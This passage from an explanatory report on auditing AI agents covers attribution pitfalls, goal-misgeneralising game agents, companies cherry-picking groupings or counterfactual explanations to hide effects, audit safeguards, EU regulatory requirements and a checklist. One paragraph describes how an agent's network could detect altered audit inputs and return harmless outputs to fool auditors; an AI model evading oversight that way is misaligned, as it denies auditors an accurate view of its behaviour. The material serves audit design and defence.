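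- If the coin's credit did fall, this could be because the network detected the coin less strongly, or because later layers made less use of the detection.
- The pictures used to label a feature show its most extreme cases. They may all contain coins even if the feature gives coins little weight.

The commenter suggested choosing the features on normal levels and computing their credits on altered levels. This would distinguish the second problem from a real loss of credit.

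These are good reasons to doubt the details of the attributions, but the agent's behaviour on the altered levels is clear without the attributions. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent is pursuing the coin should therefore move the coin and see where the agent goes. On normal levels, the coin and the end wall always appear together, so conditional removal would split the credit equally between them even if the network used only one.

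Other agents from the same project had similar habits. One learned to reach a yellow gem and, when it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, almost always went for the star. Another learned to collect keys and open chests on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. An attribution might correctly credit a key for the agent's move towards it on both kinds of level, without showing that the agent would keep collecting keys it couldn't use.

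The auditor should also ask whether the agent ever saw such features separately during training. Placing the coin at random on 2% of the training levels cut the frequency of this kind of failure to about a third. Every explanation should also include the target's value at the baseline. In the example above, an auditor who saw a baseline probability of 0.982 would immediately know that the coin explains very little.

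### When the audited company chooses the groups

A company that sees the results before choosing a grouping can pick the one that looks best. If an agent has a delete tool and ten others, there are $2^{10} = 1024$ groups that contain delete, counting delete alone and all eleven tools together. The company could compute the note's credit for each group and publish one where the credit is close to zero. It could give that group a natural name, such as "Changing files", and every number in the explanation would still be correct.

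Research on other kinds of explanations suggests that this worry is realistic. In the audits that Hwang and colleagues consider, the auditor can query the model but sees only the data the vendor has prepared. The researchers lowered the apparent importance of race by merging White people with Black people and Asian people with all others. The explanations still matched the predicted outcome about 98% of the time, so checking them against the predictions wouldn't reveal the manipulation. The researchers recommend that audits also cover how the data was prepared.

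The choice of comparison group also affects what an audit finds. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It compares a defendant with similar people who received lower risk scores. With marginal removal, this comparison revealed more evidence of racial bias than the standard one did, but age and prior offences seemed to dominate with conditional removal.

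Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study how an auditor could detect such choices. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In their invented example, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the bank picks the explanation that changes the fewest features, it must say that it would have accepted a man earning €28,000. The bank doesn't want to mention gender, so after seeing all the possible explanations, it announces that it picks the one with the shortest distance between the real and hypothetical applicants on a common scale. Under this rule, the top explanation is that the bank would have accepted her if she had a permanent job, were one year older and earned €1,000 more. Both rules are reasonable,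 and the auditor sees only the second.

They also ran a version of this on census data, with a provider who claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases all fit the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 did not. Quality scores were no more reliable as a test. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs with matching random seeds, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the honest ones, and so looked better.

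An auditor who reruns the code can confirm that it produces the published explanation, but can't tell what else the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance by disclosing all settings, agreeing on random seeds and adopting common standards for each field.

Action groups are easier to check than counterfactuals, at least for agents with few outputs, because the auditor can try every group. This requires three things from the company:

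1. *Fix the groups beforehand.* The company gives the auditor its groups and targets before it computes any attributions. The auditor adds groups of its own, including each harmful action by itself, because a company that knows its agent well may be able to guess which groups will look good. Later changes are allowed, since testing may reveal that two outputs differ, but the company has to explain them and publish the original results as well.
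2. *Release the full table of outputs by features.* The company adds the logits for each altered input, so that the auditor can also recompute log-odds. With 15 features and 15 outputs, a complete set is about 490,000 numbers, which is a small file. A language-model agent has too many possible outputs for this, so the company should release its sampled completions and the rule that sorts them into actions.
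3. *Report results under rival groupings.* The auditor repeats the main analysis with the alternatives listed in advance and reports any changes in sign or ranking.

An auditor who has the logits for the agent with eleven tools could check all 1,024 groups that contain delete in well under a second, and would soon find the note's effect on deletion.

These measures don't help if the network itself is deceptive. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model was biased on real data but looked unbiased in SHAP explanations, because SHAP's altered inputs often look unlike real data. An agent's network could likewise detect the altered screens and return harmless logits for them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that even when a model's predictions are public, a company can present misleadingly fair explanations if the auditor relies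 on after-the-fact explanations without inspecting the model. The survey adds that this limits what such explanations can guarantee but doesn't make auditing useless. The auditor can make deception harder by choosing the altered inputs and testing the deployed agent in realistic situations.

### What official rules ask for

The 2025 draft of *Annex 22*, part of the European rules on medicines manufacturing, would require companies that test AI models for critical uses to record which features contributed to a particular decision. It names SHAP, LIME and heat maps as suitable tools. Reviewing these features would be part of approving the test results. PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for pharmaceutical inspectors, hosts the draft.

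The draft also requires that a test plan with predefined metrics be approved before testing starts, and that any deviation be justified. Action groups need the same discipline, but the draft doesn't specify which output to explain, how to group outputs or which baseline to use. Its example of a decision is "rejection". If a model had separate outputs for cracked, discoloured and underfilled products, rejection would be a group of three outputs, and the company could choose how to combine them.

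This draft would exclude many agents because it covers only models that always give the same output for the same input. It would also keep large language models out of critical uses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in summer 2026 to gather expert advice for the final text. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* news report, the agency is reconsidering the exclusion of language models.

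The EU's AI Act has more general requirements. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, including the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices and the expected output. If a company builds an explanation tool into its product, the tool's action groups could reasonably count as design choices. The wording less clearly covers groups chosen later for a separate audit.

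According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, these obligations start in December 2027 for one set of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply with the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management.

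EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to support the AI Act's requirements in aviation.

Regulators have little agreed vocabulary for prescribing targets. Saulières drew on 12 earlier surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and found no consensus even on how to classify the methods. For now, auditors should set requirements for groups, targets and baselines in the terms of each audit.

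### A checklist for the audit record

- The question in one sentence, and the target as a formula.
- The version of the agent, and whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.
- Every output and its group, with the evidence for each merge. For a language-model agent, the rule that sorts completions into actions.
- A separate result for each harmful action, with its probability.
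- The features, baseline, removal method, situations and random seeds.
- The target's value at the baseline and at the input.
- Who fixed the groups and when, with reasons for any later change.
- The full table of credits, and the logits for every altered input.
- Results under the rival groupings listed in advance.
- What the agent did when the auditor changed the most important features, and when the auditor separated features that always occurred together in training.
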